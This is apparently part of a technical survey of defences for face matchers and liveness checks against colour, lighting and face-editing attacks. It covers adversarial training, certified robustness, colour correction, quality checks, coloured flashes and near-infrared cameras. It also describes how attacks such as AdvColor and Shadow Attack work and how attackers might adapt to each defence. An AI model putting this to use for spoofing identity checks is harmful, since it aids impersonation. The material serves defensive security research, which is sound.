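Training on noise sometimes protects against colour attacks too. A small network trained this way kept about half its accuracy under the ReColorAdv colour attack. But noise-trained matchers lost more accuracy than ordinary ones when Kang and colleagues shifted the hue, and *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* reports a similar result for object classifiers. On ImageNet, an optimised hue shift fooled a noise-trained network on 39.9% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 34.3% for an ordinary network. Noise training may help against ReColorAdv but not hue shifts because ReColorAdv can change each colour only slightly, while a hue shift can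 change it completely.

The obvious defence is to include colour changes in S. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* does this for hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, along with rotation and noise. Its training attack also searches for the most damaging order of the changes, since the order affects the result. For example, if a pixel has the value 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, adding 0.2 and then multiplying by 1.5 gives 1.05, which software clips to 1, while multiplying first gives 0.95. Compared with using a random order, searching for the order raised the attack's success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet. Networks trained this way were on average 30% to 60% more accurate under colour, brightness and rotation attacks than networks trained with other methods. None of these were face recognition networks.

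### Training a liveness check on tints

Cao and colleagues tested defences against AdvColor, their coloured-light attack on liveness checks. They retrained CDCN++ from scratch with eight existing defences and with their own, ColorAT. They measured the AUC on clean images and on a mixture of clean images and images in five randomly chosen colours. The table gives some of the results. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises errors on clean images, and randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote.

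| Defence | AUC, clean images | AUC, clean and coloured images | Coloured images misclassified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 0.72 | 0.51 | 51 |
| TRADES | 0.87 | 0.50 | 47 |
| Denoising inside the network | 0.87 | 0.54 | 44 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.98 | 0.60 | 40 |
| ColorAT | 0.86 | 0.79 | 19 |

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so standard adversarial training was almost useless on the mixture, even though its training images included some coloured ones. TRADES and randomised smoothing used only clean images. Cao and colleagues don't report how an undefended CDCN++ did on the same mixture, so we can't tell from the table whether noise training helped a little or made things worse.

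Detectors flag altered images instead of classifying them correctly. Of the two tested, one had an AUC of 0.52 and the other, LID, reached 0.71. LID may have done better because it flags inputs whose statistics differ from those of the training images, and a strong tint changes an image's statistics a great deal.

ColorAT solves

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>B</sub>[ max<sub>s</sub> E<sub>x∈B</sub> 1( *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*t*(*x*<sub>s</sub>)) ≠ *y* ) ]

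Here B is a batch of images, *x*<sub>s</sub> is an image tinted with the three colour factors *s*, and *t* is a random transformation that is not in the set AdvColor uses to simulate camera conditions. 1(…) equals 1 when the network's output is wrong. The inner search looks for the one colour that causes the most errors across the batch, and the outer step trains the network to make fewer errors under that colour.

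Testing ColorAT only with random colours would make it look far better than it is. The retrained network misclassified just 19% of images in random colours, but when AdvColor searched for colours that would fool it, the attack still passed the liveness check in 85% of cases, down from 100%. The attack's success against the whole chain fell from 94% to 77%, and the average number of queries rose from 24,315 to more than 33,000.

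ColorAT may have failed because it trains on one colour per batch, while an attacker can choose a colour for a single portrait. Searching for a separate colour for each training image would match the attack more closely but take longer. The defence also makes CDCN++ worse on ordinary images. Retraining lowered its AUC from 0.98 to 0.86, which means it ranks about one in seven pairs of a live face and a fake in the wrong order, up from about one in 50. An operator would have to reject more live people or accept more plain prints.

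### StyleAT: training a matcher on edited faces

StyleAT, from September 2026, defends the matcher instead of the liveness check. Shapira and colleagues describe it as the first defence designed for general edits to a face, such as changes of age, pose or expression. To build it, they needed an attack fast enough to run during training.

That attack, BoundStyle, uses StyleGAN3, a network that generates a face from a list of numbers called a latent code. BoundStyle finds the code *l* that reproduces a given photograph and then searches for a small change δ to it:

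minimise sim( F(G(*l* + δ)), F(*x*<sub>e</sub>) ) subject to ‖δ‖<sub>2</sub> ≤ β

G is the generator, F is the matcher, and *x*<sub>e</sub> is the stored photograph of the same person. The bound β applies to the latent code, so the pixels can change a lot. The full attack takes 30 steps, but StyleAT uses three during training to save time.

StyleAT trains the matcher on clean photographs, on photographs edited by BoundStyle, and on edited photographs with bounded noise added. For each photograph *a*, it uses another photograph *p* of the same person and the most similar photograph *n* of someone else in the batch. The loss is

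max( 0, sim(*n*, *a*) − sim(*p*, *a*) + μ )

The loss reaches zero once the same-person similarity exceeds the other by the margin μ. StyleAT retrained an existing matcher on about 52,000 pairs of photographs. Retraining took four days on eight graphics processors, after about nine processor-days of preparation.

The table shows the percentage of same-person pairs that a ResNet matcher still accepted when the attacker had full access to the matcher and its defence. The threshold gave a false accept rate of 1%. StyleAT did not train on the DiffPrivate attack.

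| Attack and strength | LFW, ordinary | LFW, StyleAT | VGG-Face, ordinary | VGG-Face, StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| BoundStyle, β = 1 | 93.5 | 97.7 | 84.0 | 88.5 |
| BoundStyle, β = 2 | 70.8 | 84.3 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| BoundStyle, β = 3 | 39.5 | 50.7 | 34.6 | 35.3 |
| DiffPrivate, strength 6 | 33.8 | 47.2 | 17.4 | 18.1 |

StyleAT helped in every row with an attack and didn't reduce accuracy on clean photographs. At the highest strengths it made little difference on VGG-Face, where the test used only 156 pairs. The gains were larger when the attacker built the images on the undefended matcher, up to 33 percentage points for BoundStyle and 51 for DiffPrivate.

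The strongest edits also make the person harder for people to recognise. Shapira and colleagues asked 181 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They answered correctly for about 85% of clean pairs, but only 64.8% at β = 1, 48.2% at β = 2 and 33.2% at β = 3. In the last two rows for BoundStyle, the matcher is therefore scored as correct for accepting many pairs that people would reject.

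Shapira and colleagues didn't test colour or lighting as separate attacks. They found five main directions in BoundStyle's changes to the latent code. One altered both the lighting and the shape of the nose, and the other four altered age, skin smoothness, pose and face width. StyleAT's training therefore includes some lighting changes, but nobody has measured how well it works against a colour filter or a lamp. It also doesn't protect a liveness check.

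Some experiments are indirectly relevant to colour, because BoundStyle's changes are broad and smooth, like a tint. Adding noise to StyleAT's training changed the results against BoundStyle by about one point in either direction. JPEG compression, blur and similar filters raised accuracy by at most 6 points. Training on adversarial patches sometimes made the matcher worse, by up to 6 points. If colour filters behave like BoundStyle, defences against noise or patches won't help much against them.

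### What a certificate guarantees

Adversarial training doesn't rule out a better attack. A certificate of radius ε for an image *x* is a proof that the network gives the same answer to every image within distance ε of *x*, so no attack within that distance can change the answer.

Randomised smoothing is a common way to obtain certificates for the L2 norm. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least *p* (greater than one half), the radius is

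R = σ · Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64, for pixel values from 0 to 1.

The earlier filter, which multiplies green by 0.7, changed a face image by an L2 distance of 19.8, about 30 times this radius. More noise wouldn't solve the problem. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) reports that the radius can be at most about 4σ, even if all the copies agree. To cover the filter, σ would have to be about 5, or five times the whole range from black to white, and the face would no longer be visible.

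A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is correct. Ghiasi and colleagues exploited this with their Shadow Attack, which looks for a large change δ that maximises

L(*x* + δ) − λ<sub>c</sub> C(δ) − λ<sub>tv</sub> TV(δ) − λ<sub>s</sub> D(δ)

L rewards a wrong answer. C penalises a change in the average of each colour channel, TV penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and D penalises differences between the changes to the red, green and blue channels. Together they produce a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas that looks more like a change of lighting than a tint. The attack also averages L over hundreds of noisy copies of the image. This moves the image deep inside the region where the classifier gives the same wrong answer, so the certificate is large.

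The table compares the average certified radius of ordinary images with that of attack images.

| Image collection | σ | Ordinary images | Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrongly classified images had larger certificates than the ordinary ones. On ImageNet, their certificates were larger only at the lowest noise level, and only slightly, although the attack tried just ten of the 999 possible wrong labels. The certificates are mathematically valid, since all images within the radius get the same label. But they don't show that nobody has tampered with the picture, so a large certificate isn't a reason to trust an image.

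### Certificates for filter settings

A certificate can instead cover a range of filter settings. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool for this, Semantify-NN. It places a layer *g*<sub>x</sub> in front of the network *f*. This layer takes the settings, such as a hue shift, and outputs the altered version of the photograph *x*. The combined network *f*(*g*<sub>x</sub>(·)) has one or two inputs instead of thousands of pixel values, and existing tools for norm bounds can then check every setting within a limit.

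Those tools can handle *g*<sub>x</sub> only in certain forms. As the hue moves round the colour circle, each of the red, green and blue values alternates between staying constant and rising or falling in a straight line. Semantify-NN can therefore write a hue shift as a sum of ReLU functions, which neural networks already use.

Testing a fine grid of settings can miss failures between the grid points. Mohapatra and colleagues give the example of an image that is classified correctly when rotated by 30° and by 30.00009° but misclassified at some angle in between. Their method certified ranges 100 to 1,000 times larger than those obtained by converting the same changes to pixel norms. Splitting the range into smaller parts extended the certified ranges by a further 100% to 300%. The tests used handwritten digits, traffic signs and the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

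The calculation is slow, but *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) speeds it up by choosing better splits for hue, saturation, lightness, brightness and contrast. With a limit of 90 minutes, its method verified 96% of the largest ranges that could be certified, in an average of 29 minutes. Earlier splitting methods verified 73% in 58 minutes. At the new method's speed, a developer could audit a sample of images before release, but a door entry system could not run the calculation for each visitor.

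*TSS* (2020) adapts randomised smoothing to such changes by randomly varying the settings instead of the pixels. For brightness, adding *b*<sub>1</sub> to every pixel and then *b*<sub>2</sub> is the same as adding *b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>, so the formula for R applies to the shift itself. With σ = 0.3 and *p* = 0.9, the certificate covers every brightness shift up to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. On an aligned face, a shift of 0.38 has an L2 length of about 74, far more than any useful pixel certificate covers. The shifts add up this way only if the software doesn't clip pixel values between them.

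Later work covers more kinds of change. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to transformations that don't combine as simply. *General Lipschitz* (2023) certifies several changes at once and reports a certified accuracy of 0.62 for contrast factors from 0.6 to 1.4 combined with brightness shifts of up to 0.4. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier is certified to label correctly across the whole range. Certified accuracy fell to 0.06 when the changes also included moving the image by up to 15 pixels, even with contrast and brightness ranges half as wide. This is a serious limit because lighting and framing usually vary together in practice.

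*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers changes in colour, style, texture and background for models that process both images and text. It describes each change with a text prompt, and states that such changes have no standard quantitative ground truth. The certificate therefore doesn't correspond to an exact set of image filters or lighting conditions.

None of these methods appears to have been used to certify a face matcher or a liveness check against colour changes. AdvColor would be a natural case to try, because its tint has only three settings. A verifier could try to prove that no tint within a given range makes CDCN++ accept a particular print. The proof would cover the simulated tint, but not glare on the paper or the camera's colour processing.

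### Greyscale input and colour correction

Some defences alter the picture before it reaches the network. Converting it to greyscale stops any attack on the matcher that changes colour but preserves luma. Bhatta and colleagues found that greyscale caused almost no loss of accuracy for large matchers and no consistent disadvantage for any of the four demographic groups they tested. They also point out that greyscale images take up less storage, leaving room for more training images, which can raise accuracy. An attacker could respond by changing luma instead, with a colour curve or a side light.

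If a liveness check used greyscale input, AdvColor's coloured lamp would do little more than make the print uniformly brighter or dimmer. But the check could no longer use the colour errors that printers introduce, so it might accept more prints even without the lamp. Cao and colleagues didn't test this trade-off.

Colour correction tries to remove the tint and keep the rest of the colour, as a camera's white balance does. One simple method, called grey world, scales the three colour channels so that they have the same average. In the software version of AdvColor, each channel is a fixed multiple of the same greyscale picture, so grey world would restore that picture exactly unless values had been clipped or rounded. Correction is less effective against a real lamp. If the lamp gives off almost no light in one channel, the camera records mostly noise in that channel, and the correction amplifies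 it.

Grey world can also harm legitimate users. On a tightly cropped face, it treats the skin's colour as a tint and removes it. This would have little effect on a matcher that hardly uses colour, but it would remove a useful cue for a liveness check. Correcting every face towards one "typical" skin colour would be worse, because it would most distort the faces whose skin colour is furthest from that reference. An attacker could also adapt by varying the light across the picture.

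### Rejecting unnatural colour and uneven light

A system can also reject a picture and prompt for another. The international standard ISO/IEC 29794-5 defines quality measures for face images, including separate ones for natural skin colour and even lighting. The free software OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality) implements them.

A single overall quality score is a weak substitute for these. The score that Cao and colleagues used barely changed when their portraits were tinted, averaging 0.606 before the attack and 0.595 afterwards. It did hinder attackers who ignored it. In a trial on 50 images, colours chosen only to fool the liveness check had an average quality of 0.33, and the attack succeeded against the whole chain 29% of the time. When the search also rewarded quality, the average rose to 0.56 and the success rate to 94%.

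A measure of skin colour should catch AdvColor's strong tints more directly. Cao and colleagues tested two commercial products, and the one that accepted fewer attack photographs often rejected pictures taken in coloured light. An attacker could search within the natural range for a colour that fools the liveness check. That range is much smaller than the set of all tints, but we don't know whether it contains a colour that works.

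For uneven light, software can compare the left and right halves of the face. If *l*<sub>i</sub> and *r*<sub>i</sub> are the shares of pixels in each half that fall in brightness band *i*, their overlap is

U = Σ<sub>i</sub> min(*l*<sub>i</sub>, *r*<sub>i</sub>)

U is 1 when the two halves have the same brightness distribution and 0 when they share no bands. In the earlier relighting example, one cheek rose from 160 to 200 and the other fell to 80, which would push U towards 0. Light that changes both halves equally would pass the check, so an attacker could restrict the search to such light.

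These checks can also reject legitimate users under warm bulbs, beside a window or in front of a bright screen. How they affect people with different skin tones depends on the measure. Skin varies more in lightness than in hue, so a minimum-brightness rule would reject more people with dark skin than a hue rule would. A colour range based mainly on light-skinned people could still exclude others. The overlap U compares a face only with itself, but in an underexposed picture most values lie near black, so U can be high even under a strong side light. Cameras underexpose dark skin more often, so U would miss more attacks in pictures of people with dark skin.

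### Coloured flashes

Some phone-based liveness checks show an unpredictable sequence of colours on the screen and test whether the face reflects it. If *R* is the share of light that the skin reflects, *A* the light already in the room and *F* the pattern of screen light on the face, the camera records

*I*<sub>k</sub> = *R* ⊙ (*A* + *c*<sub>k</sub>*F*)

in one colour channel, where *c*<sub>k</sub> is the strength of that colour in flash *k*. Subtracting two frames gives *R* ⊙ (*c*<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>2</sub>)*F*. The room light *A* cancels, and so does a steady coloured lamp like the one in AdvColor.

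A printed photo also reflects the flashes, so checking the colour sequence isn't enough to detect it. The check must also examine the pattern *F*, which varies over the nose and cheeks of a real face but is nearly uniform on flat paper. A recorded video is easier to detect because its colours don't follow the new sequence.

The signal from the flashes is weaker on darker skin. Suppose two flashes add 0.2 and 0.1 to the light in one channel. Skin that reflects half of that light produces a difference of 0.05 between the frames, and skin that reflects a quarter produces 0.025. Camera noise doesn't shrink in proportion, so a fixed threshold would wrongly reject more people with dark skin. Daylight can also mask the light from a phone screen, and flashing colours are unsuitable for people with photosensitive epilepsy.

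An attacker might use a lamp bright enough to push the camera to its maximum value, where the subtraction no longer works, or replace the flat print with a shaped mask. The system could reject overexposed frames, but it would then fail more often outdoors. No published study appears to have tested AdvColor against a flash-based check.

### Depth and near-infrared cameras

A depth camera measures the distance to each point on the face, so it rejects a flat print whatever its colour. CDCN++ learned from depth maps but has to estimate depth from an ordinary colour picture, and Cao and colleagues suggest that light falling on a print adds misleading depth cues. Those cues wouldn't affect a depth camera.

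Depth sensing makes an attack with a printed photograph harder, because the attacker would need a mask of the right shape instead. It doesn't help when a live person uses a lamp or projector to mislead the matcher, because that person's face has real depth. The main drawback is that many phones and almost all webcams lack a suitable sensor, so a service that required one would exclude their owners. Many depth cameras use near-infrared light, which reflects more evenly across skin tones than visible light does, so results should vary less with skin tone than they do with a coloured flash.

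Near-infrared cameras can defend against coloured light because they supply their own light and filter out visible wavelengths, so a visible coloured lamp has little effect on the picture. Paper, screens and skin also reflect near-infrared differently, which helps a liveness check recognise prints and replayed videos, as Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*. Legitimate users don't need good room lighting, but operators must buy the cameras and make sure the system can match near-infrared pictures to stored photographs taken in visible light.

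Attackers can adapt to near-infrared cameras. Xie and colleagues designed face patches that are invisible to people but change how skin looks to a near-infrared camera. The attack needs the matcher's answers and confidence scores but no access to its parameters. It succeeded in 82.46% of physical tests on average across several matchers, compared with 64.18% for the best earlier method. The patches mislead the matcher but don't make a print look live, so near-infrared still helps distinguish live faces from prints.

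A system could combine a visible-light matcher with a near-infrared one and require both to accept. Someone impersonating another person would then have to fool both matchers. Someone trying to avoid recognition would have an easier task, because a failure in either matcher would be enough.
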